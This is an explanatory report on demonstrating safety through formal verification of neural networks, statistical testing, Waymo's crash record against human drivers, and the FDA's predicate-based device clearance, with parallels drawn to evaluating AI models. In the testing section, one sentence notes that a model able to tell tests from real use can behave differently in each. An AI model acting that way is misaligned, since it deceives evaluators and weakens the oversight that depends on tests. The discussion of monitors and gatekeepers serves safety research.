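Reluplex had a similar weakness. It used inexact arithmetic because exact arithmetic would have made it at least ten times slower. It measured its accumulated rounding error every 5,000 steps and restored its equations if the error exceeded one millionth. Katz and colleagues acknowledge that this increases confidence in the results but does not guarantee that they are correct.

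### How large a network the tools can handle

Verification tools have improved greatly since 2017. An annual competition, VNN-COMP, now includes the ACAS Xu requirements as a routine exercise, with a limit of about two minutes per query. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports that the winning tool settled 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track, proving 1,982 and finding counterexamples for 1,182. The runner-up, Vibecheck, settled 3,108. Its developers had an AI coding agent write it over two months.

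The largest network in the competition is an image classifier with 138 million parameters, about 10,000 times as many as an ACAS Xu network. Competitors only have to determine whether changing a particular image, by anything from one pixel to the whole image, can cause a misclassification. Leading developers seldom publish the size of their language models, but a trillion parameters is a plausible order of magnitude. That would be about 7,000 times the size of the image classifier and 75 million times that of an ACAS Xu network.

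Language models are hard to verify because of their architecture as well as their size. They are transformers, and the competition has a benchmark for image-classifying transformers. To make verification feasible, the benchmark's designers reduced these transformers to about 70,000 parameters, and the resulting models classify only about 60 percent of ordinary images correctly.

Another benchmark deals with language, and one of its tasks is to detect when a user is asking whether they are talking to a machine. A large language model converts each sentence into a list of numbers, which a network of about 4,000 parameters then classifies. The proof covers only the small network, so it cannot establish that the large model will place every rewording of a question within the range the tool checked.

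The tools also make mistakes. Ladner and colleagues list 94 results from the fourth-placed tool, and one from the winner, that were incorrect or lacked a valid counterexample. In the long term, they want every tool that reports a requirement as proved to supply a proof that another program can check.

### Guaranteed safe AI

David Dalrymple and other researchers want to extend mathematical guarantees to far more capable systems. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024) sets out a family of approaches with three components:

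- A world model is a mathematical description of how the AI system and its surroundings affect each other.
- A safety specification is the property that the system must satisfy.
- A verifier produces a quantitative guarantee that the system satisfies the specification, given the world model. The guarantee can take forms other than an outright proof.

Bak and Tran's analysis has a model (equations for the flight of two aircraft), a specification (the 500-foot rule) and a verifier (the backward search). Katz and colleagues had specifications and a verifier but no model of flight, so their method could not detect that a series of individually acceptable answers would end in a collision.

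Safeguarded AI, a programme of the British research agency ARIA, may be the best-funded attempt to put these ideas into practice. Dalrymple, its first leader, originally planned a "gatekeeper", an AI system that would help people build products with mathematical safety guarantees for uses such as energy networks and clinical trials. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page describes an £18 million award to a non-profit organisation to develop the machine learning for it.

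ARIA reports that Dalrymple has since become a technical adviser and Nora Ammann has taken over as director. In *Safeguarded AI*, the revised plan of May 2026, Ammann gives two reasons why the programme changed course. AI was advancing faster than expected, so the programme moved the £18 million into open-source tools that AI agents can use to write and check proofs. International agreement to deploy powerful AI only through gatekeepers had also become less likely. The programme now concentrates on making society more resilient, starting with cybersecurity, and is due to end in late 2027.

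The new plan is more modest about controlling frontier AI, but it starts in an area where proof has a better record. Ammann cites an American defence programme that put formally verified software, including the seL4 operating-system core, on real vehicles. The software withstood sustained attacks by expert testers, even on a crewed helicopter. Such proofs used to require so much human work that they were impractical for most projects, but AI agents could reduce that work.

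### Whether anyone can model the physical world well enough

In the 2024 essay *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, Andrew Dickson objects that a proof is about symbols and applies to the physical world only as far as its model of that world is accurate. Dickson argues that the most worrying AI threats involve systems too complex to model accurately, such as human bodies and societies, and that even a perfect model would need more precise data about starting conditions than anyone could collect.

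Großmann adds that some relevant facts may not exist yet. He imagines an AI system that invented the transformer in 2000. People at the time could reasonably have considered the invention harmless, and no world model then could have included all the consequences of modern language models.

One reply is that a world model can leave out most of the world. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* requires a model of only the effects that matter to the specification, and suggests allowing for more possibilities than will really occur. An engineer who doesn't know the exact strength of the wind can prove that a bridge will stand in any wind up to some generous limit.

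This works for bridges because the generous limit still leaves room for a safe design, but aircraft are harder. If the world model includes intruders that can fly faster than the aircraft and manoeuvre to hit it, no advice can guarantee safety. If it includes only intruders that fly straight, a proof may be possible, but it will not cover intruders that turn. A world model for a general-purpose AI system would have to be broad enough to cover the behaviour of millions of people, some of them hostile, yet narrow enough to allow a proof.

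Another reply is that AI systems could learn the world model. *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026) proposes agents that refine a predictive model as they act and build a simpler symbolic version of it for formal analysis. It cites research in which the error from this simplification can be measured. Measuring the error would help with the gap between the two models, but the detailed model could still be wrong about the world. Yu (2026), in *Towards Safe World Models*, reviews 163 works and concludes that accurate predictions alone do not make a learned world model safe to rely on. Errors can also enter through observations, memory or planning, and later updates can preserve them.

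As a partial remedy, Ammann's plan includes a monitor that would run after deployment, compare incoming observations with the world model, and raise an alarm when they disagree. In some systems, a simpler backup controller could then take over. This protection makes sense for a power grid, where operators may have time to react. It is less useful when the model's error is discovered only after it has caused irreversible harm.

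Dickson's objection is therefore strongest against guarantees about an AI system that acts freely in the world, and much weaker against guarantees about software, whose environment is largely a processor and a programming language that people have already defined precisely.

### Cheap proofs and expensive specifications

The difficulty of writing proofs used to be a strong argument against plans of this kind, but that argument weakened considerably in 2026. In September, Anthropic published the first complete computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which dozens of AI agents working under one researcher wrote in 11 days (*Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2*, Anthropic, November 2026). *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (Axiom Math, October 2026) describes a computer-checked proof of the classification of finite simple groups, whose human proof runs to about 15,000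 pages. Dozens of agents completed it in 24 days and exposed errors in the published arguments, most of them minor.

A program much simpler than the agents that write such a proof checks every step, so people don't need to trust the agents, but they do need to trust the statement being proved. This is easy for Fermat's Last Theorem, because the statement fits on one line: no positive whole numbers *a*, *b* and *c* satisfy *aⁿ* + *bⁿ* = *cⁿ* for any whole number *n* greater than 2. Nobody can write a comparable line for "this model will not help anyone do serious harm".

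The agents also had human proofs to work from in both cases. No one can explain from a trillion-parameter model's weights, even informally, why it would always behave well. Writing proofs faster does not provide that explanation, and the worst-case limits on checking networks still apply.

For ACAS Xu, a faster solver might have settled the 5 cases that ran out of time. It would not have corrected the mistaken requirement that 35 networks broke, or revealed the collisions, because nobody had set out to check for them. Ammann expects the same pattern on a larger scale: as proofs become easier to produce, trust will depend on the specifications and assumptions, which people must then examine carefully. Part of the programme's money goes to tools that help people write specifications and look for hidden assumptions and awkward cases in them.

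For now, easily produced proofs are most useful for the conventional software around a model, such as code that checks its outputs or restricts its access to other computers. For example, without proving anything about an agent's intentions, a developer could prove that the agent cannot send data outside a particular network. That guarantee would still depend on the hardware working correctly and on the list of the network's connections being complete.

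A specification can also be a comparison, such as Ammann's example of an upper limit on the probability of a harmful outcome relative to doing nothing. AI agents might one day prove that a power-grid controller meets such a limit, but people would still have to choose the limit, model what would happen to the grid without the controller, and decide whether the limit applies to the average risk or to each person's risk.

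## Driverless cars: how much testing can show

Nobody can model pedestrians, cyclists and other drivers well enough to prove that a driverless car is safe among them, so the evidence comes mainly from counting crashes. Simple arithmetic gives the amount of driving needed to support a given safety claim, and the same arithmetic applies to tests of a language model. Driving also has a long record of how often people fail at it, which most tasks given to AI lack.

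### How many trials without a failure

Suppose a system fails in a share *p* of trials, and each trial is independent of the others. Its chance of getting through one trial is 1 − *p*, and its chance of getting through *n* trials in a row is (1 − *p*)^*n*. A tester who has seen no failures can be 95 percent confident that the failure rate is below *p* if a system with rate *p* would manage such a run at most 5 percent of the time:

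*(1 − p)^n ≤ 0.05, so n ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p)*

The natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3, and for small *p* the logarithm of 1 − *p* is very close to −*p*. Therefore:

*n ≈ 3/p*

Showing that a system fails less than once in a thousand trials takes about 3,000 trials without a failure, and showing that it fails less than once in a million takes about 3 million. If one failure occurs, the number of trials needed rises to about 4.7/*p*, where *p* is the failure rate the system is claimed to stay below.

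*Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016), a report from the American research institute RAND, applies this reasoning to road deaths. In 2013, the United States had 1.09 road deaths per 100 million miles driven. To show with 95 percent confidence that driverless cars have no higher a death rate, a fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death. This would take 12.5 years for a hundred cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles per hour. There were 77 reported injuries per 100 million miles, so the same test for injuries would require only 3.9 million miles without one, which the fleet could drive in about two months.

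Software engineers had already met this limit in aviation, where the target for the most critical functions is one failure in a billion hours. By the 3/*p* rule, a single computer would have to run without failure for more than 340,000 years to show this, and a thousand computers together for more than 340 years. In 1993 Ricky Butler and George Finelli of NASA concluded that nobody could establish such reliability by testing. Running several separately written programs together does not avoid the problem, because the calculation assumes that they fail independently, and confirming that would also take an infeasible amount of testing.

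Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini reached a similar conclusion in the same year using Bayesian statistics, which treats probability as a degree of belief. By their analysis, someone who knows only that a system has run for 1,000 hours without failing should give it roughly even odds of running another 1,000 without failing. Much stronger confidence has to come from something other than the test, such as knowledge of the design.

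### Comparing two failure rates

Showing that a new system is better than an old one can sound easier than showing that it meets a fixed limit. It often takes more tests, because both rates are uncertain and the tester has to measure the gap between them. If the old model misbehaves at rate *p₁* and the new one at rate *p₂*, the number of test runs needed for each model is approximately:

*n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²*

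The 1.96 corresponds to 95 percent confidence in a test for a change in either direction. The 0.84 corresponds to 80 percent power, or an 80 percent chance of detecting the improvement if it is real.

To compare a model that misbehaves once in 10,000 runs with a successor that does so once in 20,000, the formula gives about 470,000 runs of each, or 940,000 altogether. In that many runs, the old model would misbehave about 47 times and the new one about 24 times. With only 10,000 runs each, the expected counts would be 1 and 0.5, which would give almost no evidence about which model is better.

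If the tester already knew the old model's rate exactly, about 157,000 runs of the new model would be enough. Testing against a fixed limit can take even fewer runs. 30,000 runs without misbehavior show that a model misbehaves less than once in 10,000 runs. But the improved model would have only about a 22 percent chance of passing that test, since it would misbehave 1.5 times on average in 30,000 runs.

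Small improvements are especially hard to detect, because halving the improvement roughly quadruples the miles needed. Kalra and Paddock calculate that a fleet with 20 percent fewer deaths per mile than human drivers would have to drive about 11 billion miles to show it with 95 percent confidence and 80 percent power. A 5 percent improvement would require 215 billion miles, which would take their hundred cars nearly 10,000 years.

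Even these figures are optimistic, because they were calculated as if the human death rate were known and constant. That rate fell from 1.73 deaths per 100 million miles in 1994 to 1.09 in 2013, and Skeptic's *Driverless Cars and Human Error* gives the federal figure for 2024 as 1.19. Kalra and Paddock add that a non-inferiority test, which checks only that the cars are not worse than human drivers by more than a small margin, could need fewer miles if the cars were actually better.

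### When the arithmetic fails

In *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a post to an engineers' mailing list, Jones (2025) quotes Strigini on the RAND calculation. Strigini agrees with its conclusion but points out that it assumes that neither the system nor the way it is used changes.

Suppose an AI agent misbehaves in one of every 100 runs where two of its instructions conflict, and never otherwise. If conflicts occur in one of every 10,000 test runs, the agent will misbehave in about one test run in a million. If they occur in one of every 100 runs in real use, it will misbehave in about one run in 10,000, 100 times as often. More tests of the same kind would measure the test rate more precisely, but that rate would still be far below the rate in real use. A model that can tell tests from real use creates the same problem even when the tasks look identical, because it can behave differently in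 each.

Changing the system also weakens the evidence. Strictly, a developer must start counting miles again after each software update, and no company would leave its software unchanged for 12.5 years. Waymo, the robotaxi company, combines the miles from all its software releases when it compares its cars with human drivers. This comparison describes the fleet's past record but cannot show that the next release is safe. Waymo uses a separate process to decide on each release. The process sets acceptance criteria and includes a structured argument that the new release poses no unreasonable risk.

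Developers can learn more from each test by choosing difficult situations. Waymo reconstructed fatal crashes between human drivers in Chandler, Arizona, and simulated its system in their place. The system avoided every crash when it took the role of the driver who had started it, and 82 percent when it took the role of the other driver. *Test case sampling optimization for safety validation of automated driving systems* estimates an accident rate from 118 selected cases of 15 seconds each, weighted by importance. This could save billions of miles of test driving, but the estimate is reliable only if the cases and weights represent real traffic.

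### Waymo's record against human drivers

Waymo researchers Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues published a peer-reviewed study covering 56.7 million miles, *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (2025). "Rider-only" means that no human driver was in the car. The researchers divided crashes into eleven types and found the largest reduction in collisions between vehicles at intersections.

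Waymo has since applied the same approach to 271.3 million rider-only miles, driven through June 2026 in Phoenix, Los Angeles, Austin, Atlanta and the San Francisco Bay Area. The counts in the last column are calculated from the percentages and differences Waymo reports.

| Outcome | Human crashes per million miles | Waymo crashes per million miles | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 0.21 | 0.01 | 95% lower (about 3 crashes instead of 58) |
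| Any reported injury | 3.77 | 0.67 | 82% lower (about 180 instead of 1,020) |
| Airbag deployment in any vehicle | 1.61 | 0.29 | 82% lower (about 80 instead of 440) |

These reductions are so large that Waymo needed far fewer miles to demonstrate them than it would have needed for a small improvement. Human drivers cover billions of miles in the same cities, so nearly all the statistical uncertainty comes from Waymo's small number of crashes.

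Waymo does not report fatal crashes separately because it has not driven enough miles to detect a significant difference from human drivers. The fleet has almost reached the 275 million miles in the RAND example, but that figure assumed no deaths. *Data: Waymo robotaxis in Phoenix crash less than humans* (2026) describes a crash in September 2025 in which a motorcyclist ran into the back of a Waymo car, fell into the road and died after another car hit them. Waymo's comparisons include crashes regardless of fault, so this death would count, and the requirement would rise to about 435 million miles.

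There is also little data on some kinds of crash. Waymo's cars had 9 head-on crashes in which an airbag deployed, compared with 13 expected at the human rate, and that difference could be due to chance. The comparison leaves out freeways, where Waymo has driven few miles, and none of Waymo's current cities gets much snow.

### An independent count

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which American insurers fund, made its own comparison in *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026). The study started from crash reports that companies must file with federal regulators. These included many trivial incidents that a human driver would never have reported to the police, such as contact with a parking gate arm. The researchers read each account and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported the crash if the car had no expensive sensors or famous name. They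 answered "clearly" or "possibly" for only 22 percent of the 736 crashes.

Waymo's driverless cars had 64 of those crashes in about 50 million miles between 2021 and 2024, or 1.28 per million miles. The rate for human drivers in the same areas was 4.06, so Waymo's was 68 percent lower. Waymo's cars also ran into the back of another vehicle 91 percent less often than human drivers did.

Teoh and colleagues found no fatal crashes in those 50 million miles, but this is weak evidence of safety. At the rate in their data, human drivers would average about 1.1 fatal crashes over the same distance, and would have none roughly one time in three. Crashes with cyclists were also too rare to interpret. Waymo had three, and the 95 percent interval ran from 62 percent below the human rate to nearly four times that rate.

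In both studies, Waymo's cars crash less than human drivers, but the human benchmarks differ. For injury crashes, Waymo uses 3.77 per million miles and Teoh and colleagues use 1.49. In San Francisco, the figures are 6.71 and 1.27.

Waymo builds its benchmark from police crash records and mileage for passenger vehicles in the counties where it operates. It then adjusts for the estimated 32 percent of injury crashes that nobody reports to the police, and gives more weight to the parts of each city where its cars drive most. Busy districts have more crashes per mile, so this weighting raises the benchmark. Teoh and colleagues use figures for whole urban areas and make neither adjustment.

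Both approaches are defensible, and the main result does not depend on the choice. Without the correction for unreported crashes, Waymo's 82 percent reduction in injury crashes would be about 74 percent. Even a deliberately harsh comparison, between Waymo's latest rate of 0.67 and the lower benchmark of 1.49, leaves a reduction of about 55 percent. (This is only a rough check, since the cities and years differ.)

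### Empty cars and missing mileage

Robotaxis often travel without passengers, so fewer people are at risk when they crash. Nearly half of the 64 Waymo crashes that Teoh and colleagues counted involved an empty car. In *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, Jang (2026) studied several companies and found that, among comparable crashes, 28 percent of those with driverless cars injured someone, compared with 66 percent of those with human drivers. The share was 44 percent for driverless cars with people inside, so empty cars explain about 42 percent of the gap.

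That finding concerns how bad a crash is once it happens, not why Waymo has fewer crashes. Airbags deploy whether or not anyone is in the car, so Waymo's similar reductions in airbag deployments and injury crashes suggest that empty cars account for only part of its advantage. Having fewer people at risk is also a real benefit, although Teoh and colleagues note that extra traffic from robotaxis could cancel it out. At Waymo's current injury-crash rate, its cars would have to drive more than five miles for every human-driven mile they replaced before injury crashes increased.

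A larger gap in the evidence is that only Waymo publishes enough mileage to calculate crash rates, and its results don't show how safe other companies' cars are. Jang avoids the need for mileage by comparing the mix of crash types. Single-vehicle crashes, for example, make up a smaller share of driverless crashes than of crashes involving human drivers. But a company's cars could have a reassuring mix of crashes and still crash too often.

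An average can also conceal new kinds of harm, as with collision avoidance in aircraft. In October 2023 a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian, who landed beneath a robotaxi operated by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. Bloomberg's *Are Autonomous Vehicles Safer Than Human Drivers?* (2026) recounts that the car dragged her about 20 feet to the kerb, whereas a human driver would probably have stopped. General Motors closed Cruise in 2024.

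### Which driver a car should beat

In 2017 an ethics commission appointed by Germany's transport ministry proposed that regulators license automated driving only if it promises to cause less harm than human driving, which the commission called a positive risk balance. If the balance is positive, risks that engineers cannot remove are not by themselves a reason to keep the technology off the road. The commission still treated complete prevention of harm as the goal, so causing less harm than human drivers was a minimum condition.

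This comparative standard does not settle how to weigh a death against minor injuries, or which human drivers to use as the baseline.

The average driver is the easiest baseline to measure and the right one for asking whether replacing today's traffic would reduce harm. But the average includes people who are drunk, distracted or aggressive. Teoh and colleagues accept that comparing a fleet with how well people could drive is equally legitimate, and say that beating the average does not by itself make a fleet safe. Streetsblog NYC's *report waymo surpasses the way too low human driver safety bar* (2026) objects in its title that the human standard is "way too low".

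In some of its pre-release work, Waymo uses a stricter model, a driver who is unimpaired and always watching the hazard. Such a driver's crash rate is hard to estimate because nobody records how many miles people drive in that state. As a rough calculation, if careful drivers had half the average rate of serious crashes, they would have had about 29 over Waymo's distance, compared with Waymo's 3. Over 25 million miles, Waymo had 92 percent fewer insurance claims for bodily injury than the general population, and 90 percent fewer than drivers of recent cars, which tend to have better safety features.

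Professional drivers might be a fairer baseline for a taxi service. A group called Impact NYC reported that Waymo has a higher rate of crashes with serious injuries or deaths than New York's for-hire fleet, a claim that Miller (2026) calls wrong in the newsletter *Changing Lanes*. Waymo says no public data allow a comparison with taxi or ride-hailing drivers across a wide range of outcomes.

Other people argue that comparing driverless cars with human drivers does not justify testing the cars on public roads. Schneier, in *AI vs. Human Drivers*, quotes a critic who points out that a drug company could not excuse deaths in a trial by saying that people would have died of cancer anyway. The analogy is persuasive because pedestrians and other drivers have not agreed to take part in the tests. It is weaker once there is good evidence that the cars reduce harm, because keeping them off the road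 then also exposes people to a danger they did not choose.

A fixed limit on deaths would avoid having to choose which human drivers to compare the cars with, but a strict limit may be impossible to verify. Bloomfield and Rushby report a judgment that people tolerate a hundred times fewer deaths from autonomous vehicles than from human-driven ones, which would imply a limit of about one death in 9 billion miles. By the 3/*p* rule, a fleet would have to drive about 27.5 billion miles without a death to show that it met this limit. RAND's *With Driverless Cars, How Safe Is Safe Enough?* (2016) suggests that allowing less-than-perfect cars on the road, rather than waiting, might help them improve sooner and save more lives overall, but warns that a public backlash after a crash could stop the industry.

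### Why this comparison is unusually strong

Waymo's evidence became convincing only after its cars had driven millions of miles among the public, so it could not have justified the first release. Comparing the cars with human drivers still has important advantages, because the baseline comes from outside the company and changes slowly. A run of slightly worse software releases would not lower it.

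Human drivers and driverless cars also have the same task of getting a vehicle through the same cities without hitting anyone. Researchers have to adjust the comparison for location and reporting habits, but they can publish those adjustments and others can change them, as the gap between Waymo's benchmark and the insurers' shows.

The comparison between Waymo's cars and human drivers counts injuries and deaths on real roads, whereas a safety test would only predict them. Waymo uses police reports to determine which injuries were serious, both for its own cars and for human drivers, so it does not judge the severity of its own crashes.

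## Medical devices cleared because they resemble earlier ones

Driverless cars are compared with human drivers, who are a stable baseline, but most American medical devices are compared with earlier devices. The maker shows that a new device is as safe and effective as one already on the market, and the new device can then serve as the baseline for the next. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has reviewed devices this way since 1976, so there are decades of evidence about comparing products with their predecessors.

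### Substantial equivalence, step by step

The route takes its name, 510(k), from a section of the law. The maker must show that its device is "substantially equivalent" to a predicate, an earlier device that is legally on the market. DiMe's *510k Decision Making Flowchart* gives the order of the FDA's decisions:

1. The FDA checks that the predicate is legally marketed.
2. It checks that both devices have the same intended use. If they don't, the new device is not equivalent.
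3. It compares their technology, including materials, design and energy source. If the technology is the same, the device is equivalent.
4. If the technology differs, the FDA asks whether the differences raise different questions of safety and effectiveness. If they do, the device is not equivalent.
5. If they don't, the FDA decides whether the maker's test methods are acceptable and whether the results show that the new device is as safe and effective as the predicate.

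Suppose a company's neural network marks possible tumours on chest scans, and its predicate is an older program that did the same job with hand-written rules. The technology differs, but the safety questions are still how many tumours the program misses and how many false alarms it raises, so the company can go on to the fifth step. If the new program also chose the treatment, its intended use would be different and the comparison would fail at the second step.

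High-risk devices are supposed to go through premarket approval instead. Their makers must provide direct evidence, normally including clinical data, that gives a "reasonable assurance" that the device itself is safe and effective. This standard is closer to an absolute threshold, although the law sets no number for it. A third route, De Novo, is for new kinds of low- or moderate-risk devices with no suitable predicate.

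About 98 percent of the devices that need review before sale go through the 510(k) route, according to the lawyer Jeffrey Shapiro in *Substantial Equivalence Premarket Review*. Many simpler devices need no review.

### Predicates that nobody had tested

The Institute of Medicine's *Medical Devices and the Public's Health* (2011), a review requested by the FDA, concluded that the 510(k) process generally does not evaluate safety and effectiveness, and cannot do so while the standard is equivalence to any previously cleared device. The chains of predicates begin with products on sale before 1976. Expert panels had sorted those products into risk classes by type, but nobody had systematically assessed the individual devices. Showing that a new device is as safe as its predicate therefore gives little assurance of its safety if nobody knows how safe the predicate was.

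The committee also looked at how often the comparison stopped a device. In fiscal years 2005 to 2007, about 15 percent of the submissions that the FDA decided for moderate- and high-risk devices involved new technology, and the FDA found 99.5 percent of those equivalent to earlier devices. That figure excludes any submissions that makers withdrew before a decision.

In its report, the Institute of Medicine committee recommended replacing the 510(k) process but said it did not see a public-health crisis. Long use of the older devices gave doctors some confidence in them. Data on harm from devices after sale were too poor to support a firm conclusion either way.

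Metal-on-metal hip implants show how badly a chain of predicates can go wrong. The FDA cleared one such implant, the DePuy ASR XL, in July 2008 without a clinical study. Ardaugh, Graves and Redberg (2013), in *The 510(k) Ancestry of a Metal-on-Metal Hip Implant*, used FDA records to trace its ancestry back more than five decades and found 95 devices.

The hip implant's surface, metal-on-metal joint and ball size each resembled those of an earlier device, but no earlier device had combined all three. RAPS's *Regulatory 'Loophole' Allowing Unsafe Devices to be Marketed, Say Researchers* (2013) reports that the researchers called this a "split predicate". The claim of equivalence ultimately rested on three artificial hips from before 1976. Their makers had discontinued all three long before 2008 because patients needed repeat operations much more often than with other hips.

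In 2010 the joint registry for England and Wales reported that about 13 percent of ASR XL implants had needed a repeat operation within five years. That was more than four times the rate for all hip replacements. DePuy recalled the implant worldwide the same year.

A small trial, with roughly 110 patients for each type of hip followed for five years, would have had an 80 percent chance of detecting a rise in the failure rate from 3 to 13 percent, by the formula for comparing two failure rates. Ardaugh and colleagues note that the problem appeared in the Australian registry after only nine months.

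The FDA eventually stopped accepting comparisons with earlier devices as grounds for clearing metal-on-metal total hip implants. An order described in the FDA's *Metal-on-Metal Hip Implants* has required premarket approval for them since May 2016. The FDA says no approved device of this kind was on the American market when the order took effect.

Surgical mesh has a similar history. *The regulatory ancestral network of surgical meshes* identifies 11 meshes that each had more than 100 descendants. Two dated from before 1976, and six had no public summary in the FDA's database. The summaries for the other three mentioned laboratory tests without giving results, and none of the 11 had public clinical data. Unpublished data may exist, but surgeons could not have checked them.

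### Predicates with a record of recalls

A maker can use a recalled device as a predicate unless the FDA has formally removed it from the market or a court has found it adulterated or misbranded. A recall may involve withdrawing, correcting or relabelling a device. The FDA reserves Class I, its most serious recall category, for faults with a high probability of serious harm or death.

*Use of Recalled Devices in New Device Authorizations* (2023) examines 156 devices that had Class I recalls between 2017 and 2021. The researchers identified predicates for 127 of them, and 56 of those (44 percent) had a predicate with its own Class I recall. Compared with matched devices whose predicates had no Class I recall, devices with recalled predicates had 6.4 times the risk of a later Class I recall (95 percent interval, 3.6 to 11.4).

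*Association Between Regulatory Submission Characteristics and Recalls of Medical Devices* (Everhart et al., 2023), a larger study, found a weaker link. Everhart and colleagues used a text-reading algorithm to find the predicates of 35,176 devices cleared between 2003 and 2018. By the end of 2020, 11.4 percent of the devices had had a Class I or Class II recall. The probability of a recall was 9.3 percentage points higher for devices whose predicates had three or more ongoing recalls, but fewer than 1 percent of devices had such predicates. Devices with more predicates also had slightly more recalls, which fits the worry about combining features from several earlier devices.

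Neither study proves that a recalled predicate causes later recalls. Some kinds of device, such as those that keep patients alive, are more likely to have serious recalls regardless of their predicates, and matching may not fully remove that difference. A recalled predicate is still a useful warning, and checking for one takes little effort.

### AI devices and their ancestors

The FDA's public list of AI-enabled devices had 1,614 entries on September 5, 2026, by a count from the technology vendor IntuitionLabs. Of these, 1,553 (96.2 percent) came through the 510(k) route, 40 through De Novo and 21 through premarket approval. The FDA cautions that the list is incomplete. The 510(k) share was the same at the end of 2025, at 1,376 of 1,430 devices, according to AuntMinnie's *Radiology dominates thirty years of FDA AI device approvals*.

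Muehlematter and colleagues (2023) traced the predicate networks of AI devices cleared between 2019 and 2021 and found that more than a third descended directly from devices without AI. In radiology, the AI's task often changed along the chain. A program that looks for disease in an organ might descend from one that measures the organ, although the two can fail in quite different ways.

The FDA still clears most AI devices by comparing them with earlier ones. *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration* (Almarie, Gonzalez-Gonzalez and colleagues, 2025) studied all 168 AI devices authorised in 2024, of which 159 used the 510(k) route. Of their 141 different main predicates, 50 (35 percent) did not use AI. The predicates had typically been on the market for only about two years, so there had been little time for problems to emerge.

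Outsiders can seldom tell whether performance is declining from one device to the next in a chain. Only 49 of the 168 public summaries gave both sensitivity (the share of real cases that a device detects) and specificity (the share of healthy people it correctly identifies as healthy).

Recalls provide some evidence of how devices perform after clearance. MedTech Dive describes a study by Tinglong Dai and colleagues of 950 AI devices authorised through November 2024. Sixty of them, about 6 percent, were recalled, most often because of diagnostic or measurement errors. Devices without clinical validation were more likely to be recalled, and about 43 percent of recalls came within a year of authorisation. The share of devices recalled is likely to rise, since many were new when the study ended.

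### How small losses accumulate

The ASR XL combined a poor starting point with a large untested change. A chain can also become dangerous through many small steps. If each device may be a fraction *m* riskier than its predecessor, the risk after *n* steps can reach:

*R(n) = R(0) × (1 + m)^n*

If each device may be up to 5 percent riskier than its predecessor, the tenth successor may have 1.05^10, or about 1.63, times the original device's risk, even though every device passed its own comparison. After 15 steps the risk can more than double. If the regulator instead compares every device with the original, the limit stays at 1.05 times the original risk, however long the chain becomes.

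These figures are upper limits, and a device that improves on its predecessor offsets earlier losses. The 510(k) standard also requires a new device to be as safe as its predicate, but tests can't detect small differences, so in practice a slightly less safe device can pass. To detect a 5 percent rise in a hip's five-year rate of repeat operations, from 3 to 3.15 percent, researchers would need about 208,000 patients with each implant. Together that is 416,000 patients, more than the 327,000 total hip replacements that American hospitals performed in a year, according to UCSF's *A Call to Prevent Unsafe, High-Risk Medical Devices From Reaching Patients* (2013).

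The same arithmetic applies when AI developers compare each model with the last, whether they are applying the European test for a "similarly safe or safer" model or using one generation of AI to help align the next.

### Biocreep in drug trials

Drug researchers call this problem biocreep. When an effective treatment exists, it may be unethical to give patients a placebo, so researchers run a non-inferiority trial to show that a new drug is not much worse than the existing one. If a slightly worse drug passes and becomes the standard treatment, the next trial may use it as the baseline.

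In a hypothetical infection, 40 percent of patients recover on a placebo and 80 percent on the original antibiotic. Each new drug can pass its trial while being up to 10 percentage points worse than the last. If four successive drugs each lose the full 10 points, the recovery rate falls back to 40 percent. The fourth drug is then no better than a placebo, but no trial has compared the two.

A decline that fast is unlikely, because a drug that is exactly 10 points worse has only about a 2.5 percent chance of passing. But in a trial large enough to give an equally good drug a 90 percent chance of passing, a drug that is 5 points worse would pass about 37 percent of the time. Eight such drugs in a row would also eliminate the benefit.

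Researchers can prevent this by using the best available treatment as the baseline and tying the margin to the benefit that earlier placebo trials established. In the example, they could require every new drug to keep at least half of the original 40-point benefit. A drug would then fail if its recovery rate might plausibly be below 60 percent, however many drugs had come before it.

### Three ways to stop the drift

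Comparing every new device with the same original prevents small losses from accumulating, but this helps only if someone has shown that the original was acceptable. If the FDA had compared every metal-on-metal hip with the discontinued models from before 1976, it would have preserved a bad standard. A fixed baseline can also become too lenient as medicine improves. One solution is to replace the baseline only with a device that has proved better.

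Regulators can also retire old predicates. Age alone is a poor reason, since Everhart and colleagues found slightly fewer recalls among devices whose newest predicate had been on the market longer. With an older predicate, there has been more time to discover faults. Serious unresolved faults, or results well below those of current alternatives, are better reasons to retire a device.

Regulators can require direct evidence for large changes. A comparison on paper is least reliable for these changes, and a trial of practical size is most likely to find a problem, as with the ASR XL. Rita Redberg, who worked on the hip study, argues in the UCSF article that high-risk devices should have randomised trials, which even premarket approval does not always require.

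### The case for the 510(k) route

Comparison with an earlier device is often sensible for small improvements. If the maker of an infusion pump fits a longer-lasting battery, nearly everything hospitals have learned about the old pump still applies. Tests of the battery and its connections would be more informative than a new trial of the whole pump.

The 510(k) route is also faster and cheaper. The Institute of Medicine found it less burdensome than premarket approval for both companies and the FDA. Almarie and colleagues report that the median review for the 2024 AI devices took 151 days for a 510(k) and 372 days for De Novo. Pinar Karaca-Mandic, who worked on the large recall study, says in the University of Minnesota's *Certain 510(k) medical device characteristics are associated with recalls* (2023) that the process "energizes innovation and competition". She also wants more guidance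 on which predicates to use. The Institute of Medicine concluded that the data needed to determine the process's effect on innovation did not exist.

Most cleared devices have not been recalled. In Everhart and colleagues' sample, 88.6 percent had no recall in the two more serious classes. *Risk of Recall Among Plastic Surgery Devices* (Dhawan, Boric and colleagues, 2026) found recalls for 6.2 percent of 3,194 devices, and Class I recalls for 0.3 percent. These figures are reassuring but incomplete, because a device can harm patients without being recalled.

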